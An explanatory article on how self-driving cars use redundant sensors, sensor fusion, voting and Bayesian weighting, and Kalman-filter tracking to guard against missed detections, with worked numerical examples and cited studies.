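# Software redundancy in self-driving cars: how sensor fusion, object tracking and maps guard against missed detections

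## How a self-driving car perceives the road, and what redundancy means

A self-driving car steers and brakes using a computed list of the vehicles, people and obstacles near it, with a position and speed for each. Software rebuilds this list from sensor readings many times a second, and it makes mistakes. A detector (a program that finds objects in sensor data) working on one camera image will sometimes miss a pedestrian in full view. Engineers therefore give the car more than one way to find the same object. They mount several kinds of sensor, have the software track objects from one moment to the next, and in many cars add a stored map of the road. This is called *redundancy*, which means having more than one way to do a task so that the task still gets done when one fails.

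How much a missed detection matters depends on who is driving. An *automated driving system* is hardware and software that does the whole driving task within stated conditions, such as certain streets or weather, with no human supervising. *Driver assistance* also steers and brakes, but a human driver has to supervise it and stays responsible. Tesla's Cybercab clearly has an automated driving system, because it has no steering wheel or brake pedal for anyone on board to use if the software misses a pedestrian. Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026, according to *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), a notice from the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA. The regulator opened an inquiry the same day into how Tesla had certified the vehicles.

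*On Perception Safety Requirements and Multi Sensor Systems for Automated Driving Systems* (Cassel, Bergenhem and colleagues, 2020) explains that makers of driver assistance can argue that a failing sensor may stop sending data, because the driver can take over. That argument fails at level 4, where the system does all the driving within its stated conditions and gets the car to safety by itself when something breaks. According to *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* (2026), consumer driver assistance saves money on sensors and relies on the driver as the last layer of safety, while robotaxi builders accept the cost of more sensors and computing.

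### From sensor reading to brake

Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb some way ahead. The car's sensors produce images, clouds of measured points or radio echoes, often ten or more times a second, and each of these outputs is called a *frame*. A detector, usually a neural network (a program trained on labelled examples), searches the frame for objects and outputs a list of boxes, each with a class ("pedestrian", "car") and a confidence score. The software discards boxes below a chosen score, so it can miss the pedestrian even when the network produced a box for her.

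Fusion combines information from the different sensors. Some designs merge raw or partly processed data before any detector runs, while others merge finished lists of objects. A *channel* is a chain of sensor and software that can produce a list of objects by itself. A car with three kinds of sensor may still have only one channel if all the readings go into a single network.

Tracking links detections across successive frames. If a box appears roughly where an earlier box should have moved, the tracker treats the two as one object and updates that object's *track*, the stored record of its position, speed and identity. Prediction uses the tracks to estimate where each object will be over the next few seconds; the pedestrian's predicted path now crosses the lane. Planning chooses a path and speed that keep the car clear of the predicted positions, and a controller turns the plan into steering,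 throttle and brake commands. Throughout, the car also estimates its own position from satellite signals, motion sensors and, if there is one, the map.

Each step works only with the output of earlier steps, so the planner can't brake for a person missing from the list of objects it receives. A subtler problem can arise when a step passes on its best estimate without its uncertainty. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* treats this as a central hazard because the planner then checks for collisions as if an uncertain guess were a measurement.

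### What each sensor measures

Engineers call a kind of sensor a *modality*, and three of them do most of the work of finding objects.

A camera measures the light that falls on each pixel. It captures colour and fine texture, so the car uses it to read signs, signals and brake lights. A single camera does not measure distance, so software has to infer it from apparent size, perspective and texture. In unfamiliar scenes, the inference can be badly wrong while the confidence score stays high. Darkness, glare and fog reduce the contrast that the detector needs. Many LED lamps pulse too fast for the eye to notice, and a short exposure can fall in an off phase, making a lit traffic light appear dark in the image. Makers of car cameras build in a correction for this.

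Lidar commonly works by sending out pulses of laser light and timing their echoes. The distance to an object is the speed of light multiplied by the round-trip time and divided by two, so an echo from 50 metres away arrives after a third of a microsecond. The resulting cloud of points gives the position and shape of objects precisely, by day or night, but not their colour. Fog and rain absorb and scatter the light. In heavy rain and dense fog, the chance of detecting a distant object falls well below 50%, according to *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving*, and droplets, ice or mud on the sensor's window produce false points close to the car.

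Radar measures distance in a similar way, using radio waves. It also measures how fast an object is moving towards or away from the car, from the shift in the echo's frequency. Cameras and most lidars can only work this out by comparing frames. Fog and darkness hardly affect radar, but it is weak at measuring direction. A recent production unit separates objects about one degree apart, which is 1.75 metres at a range of 100 metres. That is close to the width of a car, so two objects side by side at that range can merge into one. Radio waves also bounce between metal surfaces, and the indirect echoes can look like objects where there are none.

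### One missed frame, and an object missed until too late

A perception system can make two kinds of error about whether an object exists. A *missed detection*, or false negative, is a real object that the system does not report, and a *false alarm*, or false positive, is a reported object that is not there. In *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen*, a German paper on proving that perception is reliable, Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2018) defined the probability of detection as the chance of a report given that an object exists, and the probability of a false alarm as the chance of a report given that none does. Since a street holds many objects at once, they suggested considering one limited region at a time, which contains either something or nothing. Lowering the detector's threshold increases both probabilities, so the system misses fewer objects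 but produces more false alarms.

Benchmarks usually count misses frame by frame, but it takes more than a single missed frame to cause a crash. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) worked out how much more for one simple case, in which a car drives at 40 km/h towards another car that has stopped in its lane. Its detector reads lidar data ten times a second. Normally the car starts braking gently about 35 metres away and stops 4 metres short. If the detector begins to miss the stopped car, braking continues at first because the tracker drops a track only after nine misses in a row. Once the track is dropped, the system treats the lane as free, and the car stops braking and accelerates. In the worst case, this starts 19.65 metres from the stopped car and makes a crash unavoidable within 0.48 seconds.

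By the paper's figures, gentle braking has slowed the car from 11.1 to about 7.9 metres per second with 19.65 metres left. Accelerating for 0.48 seconds brings it back up to 9.4 metres per second and uses a little over 4 metres, leaving about 15.5. Emergency braking from that speed takes 15.4 metres at 2.86 m/s², the most this vehicle can manage. At ten frames a second, 0.48 seconds is about five frames. Adding these to the earlier nine gives fourteen missed frames, or 1.4 seconds. An ordinary car on a dry road brakes more than twice as hard and would have more room to spare.

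Fourteen is the minimum number of misses that can cause harm, and they don't have to be consecutive. Some patterns with more misses are harmless, such as two separate runs of nine, because the track comes back between them.

In ordinary scenes the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of test frames, which Salay and colleagues raised to 6.7% to allow for sampling error. The approach lasts at most 55 frames. If each miss is independent of the others, the chance of a dangerous sequence, meaning fourteen or more misses in those 55 frames, is about 1 in 87,000. For crowded scenes they had only 67 test frames, so they made a larger allowance and assumed a miss rate of 11%. That rate is less than twice as high, but it makes the dangerous sequence some 180 times as likely, with a chance near 1 in 500.

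This argument depends mostly on the assumption that successive frames are independent, as Salay and colleagues acknowledged. The assumption is reasonable for typical cars, but a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it, and then the tracker only adds nine frames of delay. Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017) made the same point about sensors in general in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*. An error in a single measurement cycle typically does no harm, because functions such as collision protection react only to information that stays consistent over several cycles. But errors tend to last, because their causes (a poorly reflecting object, a gust of rain, a low sun) often last for a few seconds.

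At higher speed, a car has less time to recover from a missed detection. In highway simulations reported in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the car in front disappeared from the perception output for more than 0.4 seconds and then reappeared. Emergency braking started 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision. The collisions happened after the car had reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object. In stop-and-go traffic, collisions were rarer, but the gap between the cars shrank to under a metre in 34.6% of runs, compared with 2.3% with normal perception.

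The location of a missed detection matters as well as its duration. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, applied the stopped-car case to a camera detector and counted a miss as hazardous only when the missed car was in the region directly ahead. Missing a parked car on the far side of the road lowers a benchmark score just as much as missing one directly ahead, but it may not affect the drive.

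### Redundancy, diversity and complementarity

Redundancy has to be defined relative to a task, because means of perception can be redundant for one task and useless for another. *Diversity* is the use of different means to the same end, such as a radar and a camera that can each detect a car ahead. *Complementarity* means that sensors supply different information, so losing one loses something the others cannot replace. Several sensors covering the same place at the same time provide *spatial redundancy*. Earlier observations that make up for a current miss provide *temporal redundancy*, as in the nine frames during which the tracker held on to the stopped car.

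Two identical forward cameras give a car redundancy without diversity, which helps with some failures but not others. If a stone cracks one lens, the other camera still covers the road. In fog, the second camera adds almost nothing, because both images lose contrast in the same way and both detectors are likely to miss the same faint shape. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* makes this point with two cameras in the same glare and two lidars in the same fog.

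As a car approaches a traffic light, its lidar can locate the pole and the lamp housing, but neither lidar nor radar can tell red from green. The camera and lidar are therefore partly redundant for detecting the light, but complementary for deciding whether the car may go, because only the camera can read the colour. A second camera would provide redundancy for that decision. A rule to stop whenever the colour is unreadable would also do so in a sense, though it makes the car cautious without recovering the missing information.

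When radar and lidar both detect a truck stopped in the lane, they are redundant because either reading is enough to justify braking. They are also diverse because they rely on different physics, so fog that defeats the lidar may leave the radar working. This holds only if the radar's software keeps echoes from stationary objects, which some systems discard because bridges, signs and parked cars produce so many. The two sensors are also complementary, since the radar measures the truck's speed directly and the lidar captures its outline. If the lidar fails, the radar reading still justifies braking, but the car loses its best evidence of whether the truck is blocking the lane or standing on the shoulder.

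Most pairs of sensors on a real car overlap on some tasks but not on others. Cassel and colleagues named this *incomplete redundancy*. Each sensor provides part of the information the car needs, and the engineer has to show that these parts, suitably combined, meet the overall safety requirement. Their method assigns each sensor a definite responsibility and has to account for changes in overlap with the weather and light.

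The number of sensors is therefore a poor measure of safety. In *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, Ferreira and Fallahi (2026) studied how far a level 4 car's equipment can be reduced. They argued that redundancy should be judged by the capabilities and failure conditions it covers. They added that direction matters too, because a car may still detect vehicles elsewhere but miss them on one side if the only sensor covering that side fails. A part that seems unnecessary when everything works may be needed after a fault. When they applied this approach to a hypothetical level 4 design, removing components saved little, while moving sensors and merging functions saved more.

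"Redundancy" also has a different meaning in this literature, which can confuse readers. *Modeling and Measuring Redundancy in Multisource Multimodal Data for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Sattari and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean duplication in training data, where overlapping cameras yield several labels for one object. Removing some duplicates left the detector's accuracy unchanged or raised it, in one overlap region from 0.66 to 0.70 on a standard measure that runs from 0 to 1. This doesn't show that a second camera on the car is unnecessary, because the camera whose labels added nothing to training may be the only one still working after the other fails.

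### What voting buys and what it costs

When several channels report on the same patch of road, the car needs a rule for resolving disagreements. The simplest is a vote. In the version Berk and colleagues analysed in 2018, an object reaches the planner only if at least *k* of *n* sensors report it. A false alarm gets through only if at least *k* sensors make the same mistake, and a real object is lost only if at least *n* − *k* + 1 sensors miss it.

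Suppose each detector misses 1% of real objects and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of the frames in which the road is empty. Suppose also that detectors err independently, which is only partly true of real sensors. If a report from either of two detectors is enough, the car misses an object only when both do, so the miss rate falls to 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. But a false alarm from either detector also counts, so the false alarm rate rises to almost 0.2%. If both must agree, the car misses an object when either detector does, so the miss rate rises to about 2% (1 − 0.99²), while a false alarm requires both to err at once, so that rate falls to 0.001 × 0.001, or 0.0001%. With three detectors and a majority rule, the car errs when any two of them do. There are three such pairs, so the miss rate is about 3 × 0.01², or 0.03%, and the false alarm rate is about 3 × 0.001², or 0.0003%.

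| Rule for accepting an object | Real objects missed | False alarms | Average time between false alarms on an empty road, at 10 frames a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 1% | 0.1% | 100 seconds |
| Either of two | 0.01% | 0.2% | 50 seconds |
| Both of two | 2% | 0.0001% | 28 hours |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.0003% | 9 hours |

With two detectors, a designer can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. A third detector makes it possible to reduce both. The last column shows why the either-of-two rule, which reduces misses, is hard to use by itself. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.2% produces many false alarms, because there are 36,000 frames in an hour and the road ahead is empty in most of them.

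If anything, the calculation understates how well voting prevents false alarms, because the fusion software matches two phantom objects only if they appear in nearly the same place, as Berk and colleagues pointed out. They also showed that voting can greatly reduce the testing needed to prove that a car is safe. Suppose the perception system may miss an object, or raise a false alarm, no more than once in a billion hours. Testing that directly would take about two billion hours of driving without a single failure. With two-of-three voting and independent errors, each sensor may fail about once in 670 hours, a rate that can be checked in a test on the order of a thousand hours. If all the sensors err together, each one has to meet the billion-hour target alone.

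Incomplete redundancy can also make the miss rate higher than calculated. The majority rule assumes that all three detectors can do the task. If thick fog disables one and the rule stays the same, the other two must both detect an object for it to count. The miss rate then rises from 0.03% to 2%, which is worse than that of a single working detector. Berk and colleagues gave the examples of a camera at night and a lidar with dirt on it. They concluded that one must restrict when the car may drive itself, counter the cause (by cleaning the sensor, for example), or redo the calculation with the smaller number of sensors.

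False alarms endanger people too, so a careful designer should not accept an unlimited number of them to avoid a miss. A false alarm can trigger emergency braking, which can hurt people inside the car and surprise the driver behind, who has no reason to expect a hard stop on a clear road. Some false alarms also persist. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a phantom object that a tracker kept alive for 19 seconds, about 25 metres in front of a car moving at 8 metres per second. Temporal redundancy was working as designed, but it preserved a false detection. The paper proposes to measure both kinds of error by braking, scoring false alarms by the needless braking they demand and misses by the hardest braking the car needs to avoid the collision.

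Guarding against false alarms reduces detections, sometimes substantially. Salvi and colleagues compared several runtime monitors, which are programs that check a detector's output and intervene when it appears untrustworthy. On hazardous misses, a neural-network monitor achieved the largest safety gain, although it intervened needlessly on 77% of the test images. Their own monitor did so on only 3%, but its measured safety gain was zero.

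*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) describes the same tension in a last-resort brake, a separate system that acts when the main one has failed to react. The brake waits for several consecutive urgent scans before braking, partly to avoid needless stops. In trials with traffic crossing the car's path, it braked without cause in 799 of 71,497 harmless cases (1.12%) and failed to brake in 24.2% of the 34,663 collisions that braking could have avoided. The paper justifies this setting by arguing that the main system should already have dealt with any crossing vehicle that stays visible for several scans. When the danger came from a braking car ahead in the same lane, the brake missed 75 of 140,292 avoidable conflicts (about 0.05%).

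## Sensor fusion: combining cameras, lidar and radar

Voting between sensors only works if the software can identify which readings come from the same object. This is hard because images, point clouds and radar echoes differ in form and come from different positions on the car at slightly different times. Fusion software has to reconcile these differences before it can combine the readings.

The sixth-generation system of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has 13 cameras, 4 lidars, 6 radars and a set of microphones that pick up sirens (Waymo, 2024). Waymo says the sensors' views overlap all around the vehicle, up to 500 metres away. *BEVFusion* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) lists 29 cameras, 5 lidars and 6 radars for Waymo's earlier cars. In February 2026 Waymo said that a new 17-megapixel chip lets it cover the surroundings with fewer cameras. The lidars and radars are meant to compensate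 when dirt or weather limits a camera's view. Short-range lidars add exact distances close to the car, where a cyclist may pass or a parked car's door may open. The system drives Waymo's Ojai vans, which opened to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles in August 2026 (Washenko, 2026).

### A shared position and a shared clock

Before the software can compare readings, it has to express them in one coordinate frame, usually one fixed to the car. *Calibration* supplies the numbers for this. Some of them describe how a camera's lens and chip turn directions into pixels. Others describe where each sensor sits and which way it points. With these numbers, the software can work out which pixel a lidar point should fall on. Apart from a factor for reduced image size, the formula in Song, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *GraphBEV++*, amounts to

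z · (u, v, 1) = K · (R · P + T)

Here P is the point's position as the lidar measured it. R rotates and T shifts it into the camera's frame. K describes the lens and image sensor, z is the point's depth in front of the camera, and (u, v) are the pixel coordinates.

Suppose the camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels. A lidar point 50 metres ahead and 5 metres to the right appears 1,000 × 5 / 50 = 100 pixels right of the image centre. If the camera has turned by one degree since calibration, points near the centre appear about 17 pixels from their correct positions. A pedestrian half a metre wide spans only 10 pixels at 50 metres, so all her lidar points land on the background beside her. At 10 metres she spans 50 pixels, and most of the points still land on her. Poor calibration therefore makes it hardest to match lidar points to small and distant objects.

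Timing errors also make objects appear in the wrong place. At 30 metres per second, a 10-millisecond difference between two sensors' clocks shifts an object's apparent position by 30 centimetres, according to *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving*. Carmakers increasingly use a network standard, IEEE 802.1AS, that keeps the clocks within a microsecond of each other. Readings from a single sensor can also need correction. If a lidar spins ten times a second, a car at motorway speed travels 3 metres during each turn. The software shifts each point to compensate, but it can only estimate how far other vehicles have moved.

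Calibration can be wrong from the start, because engineers do much of it by hand, and it can drift later as the road shakes the sensor mountings. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* traces what an unnoticed one-degree error could do. The software matches a pedestrian found by the camera to the wrong lidar points. The resulting measurement looks consistent, so the tracker reports the pedestrian's position with too much certainty. The planner then accepts a gap in traffic that is too small. A check for broken parts does not detect the error, because every part still works.

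The survey therefore recommends estimating the calibration continuously while the car drives. *CalibBEV* (D'Addeo, Cipelli and Cardace, 2026) trains a network to do this. The network converts camera and lidar data into two overhead maps, roughly estimates the rotation and shift between them, and refines the estimate by lining up the maps. On KITTI and nuScenes, two public collections of recorded drives, its rotation error was 51% and 68% lower than that of earlier methods, and its position error was 80% and 91% lower.

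### Three places to combine the data

*Early fusion* combines measurements before any detector has searched them for objects. One version projects each lidar point into the camera image and labels the point with what the image shows there, such as "person" or "road". This keeps the lidar's exact geometry but leaves most of the image unused. Liu and colleagues estimate that with a 32-beam lidar, fewer than 5% of the image's patches have a lidar point to attach to. Another version draws the lidar's distances into the image, but this makes a pedestrian's shoulder and the wall behind her neighbours in the picture even though they are metres apart. *SARFusion* (2026) adds that methods which attach image data to lidar points usually depend on accurate calibration and perform worse when the lidar degrades.

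*Feature-level fusion* first uses a network to turn each sensor's data into *features*, lists of learned numbers that describe each patch of the input. It then merges the features and runs one detector on the result. Most leading research designs now work this way.

*Object-level fusion*, or late fusion, gives each sensor its own complete detector and merges the finished lists of objects. It tolerates moderate misalignment, because software can still match two boxes half a metre apart, and it keeps working when one sensor stops. But it loses anything a detector left off its list. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* calls it the preferred choice for fallback modes where calibration can't be guaranteed. Of the three methods, it is also the only one that inherently gives the car several channels, since each sensor produces its own list.

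### Fusing features on a grid seen from above

Many current feature-level designs use a *bird's-eye-view grid*, a flat map of the car's surroundings divided into square cells. Liu and colleagues' BEVFusion set the pattern for many of them. With six cameras and one lidar, it works as follows:

1. An image network reduces each camera picture from 256 × 704 pixels to 32 × 88 patches and computes features for each patch.
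2. A patch has a known direction but no known distance. The network therefore estimates how likely its contents are to lie at each of 118 distances, spaced half a metre apart between 1 and 60 metres.
3. The software places a copy of the patch's features at every one of those distances along the line of sight, scaled by the estimated probability. If the network gives 70% to 20 metres and 10% to 35 metres, a strong copy goes to the first place and a faint one to the second. Six cameras produce about two million of these copies per frame.
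4. For each grid cell, perhaps 40 centimetres square, the software adds up all the copies that fall inside it.
5. A lidar network computes features from the point cloud and flattens them, ignoring height, onto the same grid.
6. Each cell now holds camera features and lidar features. The design joins the two lists and passes the grid through layers that combine each cell with its neighbours, which compensates for small displacements.
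7. The final layers mark the likely centres of objects on the grid and estimate each object's size, heading and velocity.

Step 4 originally took half a second, too slow for a car that needs to process ten frames a second. Liu and colleagues cut the whole image-to-grid conversion to 12 milliseconds, partly by calculating in advance which cell each copy belongs to and storing the results in a table. The table is valid only while the cameras stay in their calibrated positions. If a camera's bracket bends, the software keeps adding that camera's evidence to the wrong cells.

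Step 2 is the weak point because the camera's distances are estimates. Some designs improve them by projecting lidar points into the image, but a slight misalignment can give the pedestrian's patch the distance of the wall behind her. Song and colleagues also gave their network the distances of neighbouring lidar points, so it can learn to recover from a wrong one. During training, they shifted the camera grid at random and trained a later stage to undo the shift.

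Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) relied less on the camera in *BEVDilation*. Their design uses image features to estimate which empty cells probably belong to an object and where the lidar network should gather context, but it takes each object's position and size from lidar features alone. They deliberately misaligned the sensors and compared BEVDilation with BEVFusion on nuScenes, using a score out of 100 that falls with both missed objects and false alarms. BEVFusion's score dropped from 68.5 to 61.2, while BEVDilation's dropped only from 73.0 to 70.4.

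### Matching and merging lists of objects

For object-level fusion, each detector must supply an object's position and an estimate of its uncertainty. In a typical design, the software first converts all entries to the same coordinate frame and the same instant, using each object's speed to adjust its position. It then compares every camera entry with every lidar entry and rules out pairs that are too far apart given their uncertainty, a step known as *gating*. From the remaining pairs, it chooses the one-to-one matching with the smallest total distance, so that two people walking side by side aren't both matched to the same lidar object. Finally, it merges the matched pairs and keeps the unmatched entries as candidates supported by only one sensor.

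Suppose the camera places a pedestrian 42 metres ahead with a standard deviation (a typical error) of 2 metres, and the lidar places one at 40 metres with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. The combined standard deviation is √(2² + 0.1²), or almost exactly 2 metres. The two entries are therefore one standard deviation apart, well inside a usual limit of three. To merge them, the software weights each distance by one over its squared standard deviation:

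(42 / 2² + 40 / 0.1²) / (1 / 2² + 1 / 0.1²) = 40.005 metres

The merged distance is almost the same as the lidar's measurement. With the same weighting, an object merged from camera and radar data takes its direction mostly from the camera and its distance mostly from the radar.

All this relies on accurate uncertainties. If the camera's software wrongly gives its standard deviation as half a metre, the same two entries are 3.9 standard deviations apart and fail the gate. The car's list then contains two pedestrians where there is one. Each has the support of only one sensor, which counts against it when the software decides which candidates are real.

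### How sure two sensors can make the car

Voting treats all sensors alike, but a detection by a reliable sensor is stronger evidence than one by a sensor that often raises false alarms. Bayes' rule takes this into account. In its simplest form it uses *odds*, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't, so that a probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. If the sensors' errors are independent given the truth (that is, once we know whether an object is there, one sensor's mistake tells us nothing about the other's), then

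odds afterwards = odds before × lidar's likelihood ratio × camera's likelihood ratio

A *likelihood ratio* is the chance of a sensor's result if an object is present, divided by the chance of the same result if none is.

Suppose a patch of road contains an object 1% of the time. The lidar detects 95% of real objects and raises a false alarm 1% of the time, so a lidar detection has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.01 = 95. The camera detects 80% and raises a false alarm 2% of the time, so its ratio is 0.80 / 0.02 = 40. The absence of a detection is also evidence, with a ratio of 0.05 / 0.99, or about 0.05, for the lidar and 0.20 / 0.98, or about 0.2, for the camera.

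| Result | Odds afterwards | Probability of an object |
|---|---|---|
| Both detect | 1/99 × 95 × 40 = 38.4 | 97% |
| Only the lidar detects | 1/99 × 95 × 0.204 = 0.196 | 16% |
| Only the camera detects | 1/99 × 0.0505 × 40 = 0.020 | 2% |
| Neither detects | 1/99 × 0.0505 × 0.204 = 0.0001 | 0.01% |

The second row is the awkward one. On a car with no camera, the lidar detection alone would give a probability of 49%. Adding a camera that fails to detect the object lowers it to 16%. When an object really is there, this happens 19% of the time (0.95 × 0.20). Whether the car then acts on the lidar's correct detection depends on how high a probability the designer demands:

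| Report an object if its probability exceeds | What this accepts | Real objects missed | False alarms when the patch is empty | Makes sense if a miss is worse than a false alarm by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Only detections by both sensors | 24% | 0.02% | 1 |
| 10% | Any lidar detection | 5% | 1% | 9 |
| 1% | Any detection by either sensor | 1% | 3% | 99 |

With a threshold of 50%, the fused system misses almost five times as many objects as its lidar would alone, even though both sensors and the fusion calculation are working correctly. The last column is based on expected harm. Reporting an object is worthwhile when the probability that it is there, multiplied by the harm of missing it, exceeds the probability that it isn't there, multiplied by the harm of a false alarm. Choosing the threshold is therefore a decision about safety.

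Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, argued that false alarms mostly affect comfort, because needless braking causes no crash as long as other drivers keep a safe distance. That would favour a very low detection threshold, but Weast also pointed out that drivers often follow too closely. At ten frames a second, a false-alarm rate of 3% would also produce a false alarm about every three seconds on a single empty patch.

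The result also depends on using the right hit rate for the conditions. Suppose low sun reduces the camera's hit rate from 80% to 10%. A missing camera detection is then only weak evidence that no pedestrian is there, so the probability of a pedestrian after a lidar-only detection should be 47%. Software that still uses the 80% hit rate will calculate 16% and may discard a detection of a real pedestrian.

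Independence matters just as much when the sensors agree. If spray from a lorry triggers false alarms in both sensors, so that the camera raises one in half of the cases where the lidar does, the camera's ratio drops from 40 to 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. The probability that an object is there after two detections is then 61% instead of 97%.

### When a network comes to rely on one sensor

A jointly trained network contains no explicit hit rates for an engineer to correct. Training adjusts all its parts together to reduce errors on recorded drives, and in those recordings the lidar nearly always works. Once the lidar features account for most objects, little error remains, so training does little to improve the camera branch. The network can then score very well with both sensors but miss a car in plain view of the camera when the lidar fails. Ordinary tests don't reveal this problem because every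 sensor works in them too.

Engineers can counter it by removing sensors at random during training. For example, they might blank the lidar in 15% of training examples and the cameras in another 15%, while still penalising the network for every object it misses. The quantity that training minimises becomes

0.70 × error with both + 0.15 × error with cameras only + 0.15 × error with lidar only

A network that makes no use of its cameras now does badly on the second term, so training has to develop a usable path from each sensor. This may reduce accuracy somewhat when all the sensors work. It also prepares the network only for the kinds of failure included in training. A blank input is easy to recognise, but a camera with mud over half its lens still produces an image, and a network trained only on blank inputs may treat that image as reliable. Training therefore needs to include partial and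 gradual faults as well.

The network's structure also affects how well it copes with losing lidar. If a design attaches image data to lidar points, it can't use the camera once the points are gone. Another 2022 design, also named *BEVFusion*, avoids this by building the camera's grid without any lidar input. BEVDilation depends more on lidar. It uses cameras to suggest where an object might be, but only lidar to determine where it is, so although it coped well with misalignment, it has little to fall back on if the lidar stops.

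Other designs try to detect a failing sensor and adjust. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* describes one with three output stages, for the cameras alone, the lidar alone and both together. A routing component assesses the quality of the features for each possible object and sends that object to the most suitable stage. Most recent fusion networks still combine their inputs in a fixed way, according to *SARFusion*. For detectors already in use, *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (Dong, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) presents a small add-on that suppresses the parts of the fused grid that a degraded sensor has corrupted. It raised the detection score by 4.4% in low light but by only 1.2% when cameras dropped out.

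### Is one fused network redundant?

The best argument for fusing sensor data inside one network is that the network can use evidence too weak for any single detector to report. A pedestrian at dusk might return three lidar points and appear in the image as a faint smudge. The points might be 15 times as likely if someone is there as if nobody is, and the smudge 12 times as likely. Starting from odds of 1 to 99, the points alone would give a probability of 13% and the smudge alone 11%. Together they would give odds of 1/99 × 15 × 12 ≈ 1.8, or a probability of about 65%. If each sensor had its own detector with a threshold of 50%, neither would report her, and a program merging their lists would treat her absence from both as strong evidence that the road was empty. Designers can reduce this problem by letting detectors pass on weak candidates with their scores, but the lists then fill up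 with false ones.

Weast argued against feeding cameras, radar and lidar into a single channel. In his view, the sensors overlap but are not independent, because the channel was built to need all three. Mud on the front lens or a large metal plate that confuses the radar may then spoil the whole result. He proposed two subsystems, one using cameras and the other using radar and lidar, that could each drive the car safely alone. If each fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. Weast worked for Intel, which then owned Mobileye, a supplier that builds its systems around separate channels of this kind.

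Training with missing sensors answers part of this objection, since a fused network can learn to keep working when a lens is muddy. It doesn't help when the network itself is at fault. An overturned lorry may show up clearly in the camera, lidar and radar data, but the network can still miss it if it has never learned to recognise one. A software bug or a failed processor would also affect the data from all the sensors at once. The car therefore has redundant sensors but only one interpretation of their data. The remedy is to run a second, different method alongside the first, which *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* calls *algorithmic redundancy*. A simple lidar-only detector could do this job by flagging any solid obstacle ahead that the fused network has missed, though it would require more computing and produce more false alarms.

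Waymo fuses its sensor data inside one model. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a "Sensor Fusion Encoder" that combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and outputs objects along with learned features for the later stages. One reason for this design is speed. When something appears from behind a parked car, "milliseconds really matter", Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov said in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. A second model, which reasons about camera images much as a chatbot does, handles rare scenes such as a burning vehicle. It is too slow for real-time control, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), so it can't compensate if the encoder misses a pedestrian stepping into the road.

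According to the same article, having many specialised modules became unmaintainable as the service grew, but Waymo will not rely on a single black box. A separate safety layer on the car checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block one that risks a collision. How much this protects against a missed detection depends on where the layer gets its information. Waymo says the encoder's explicit outputs, including the objects it detects, make this kind of checking possible. If the layer relies only on those objects, it can block a bad plan that would hit a detected pedestrian, but it can't protect a pedestrian the encoder missed.

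## Object tracking: carrying evidence from one moment to the next

Fusion combines what different sensors measure at one moment, and tracking adds what they measured before. If the detector found a cyclist 15 metres ahead a tenth of a second ago and finds nothing there now, the cyclist is almost certainly still on the road. A tracker keeps her on the car's list of objects until the detector finds her again.

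Detectors leave many gaps of this kind. *Failing to Learn* (2017), an early study of perception errors in self-driving cars, reported that neural-network detectors often lose an object from one frame to the next even when hardly anything has moved. Most trackers repair such gaps through *tracking by detection*, in which a detector searches each new frame afresh and a separate program links its boxes over time. For every frame, that program does five things:

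1. Predict where each tracked object should be by now.
2. Match the new detections to the predictions.
3. Update each matched track with its detection.
4. Create a tentative track for each detection that matches nothing.
5. Delete tracks that have gone too long without a match.

*Foundation4D* (2026) tracks objects this way in recorded drives. Because it has the whole recording, it can fill a gap using later frames, whereas a car on the road has to act before those frames exist.

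### Predicting and correcting with a Kalman filter

Prediction and updating usually rely on a *Kalman filter*. For each track, the filter stores an estimate x of the object's state, such as its position and velocity, and a matrix P that describes how uncertain the estimate is. To predict, it calculates

x⁻ = F x

P⁻ = F P Fᵀ + Q

The raised minus sign marks predicted values, and ᵀ means that the matrix has its rows and columns swapped. F moves the state forward by one time step. In the simplest version, the new position is the old position plus velocity times elapsed time, and the velocity stays the same. Q adds uncertainty for everything this motion model leaves out, such as braking and turning. When a detection z arrives, the filter corrects the prediction:

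K = P⁻ Hᵀ (H P⁻ Hᵀ + R)⁻¹

x = x⁻ + K (z − H x⁻)

P = (I − K H) P⁻

H picks out the part of the state that the detector measures, here the position, and R describes the detector's typical error. The term z − H x⁻ is the gap between detection and prediction. K, the *gain*, sets how much of that gap the filter uses to correct the prediction. I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1.

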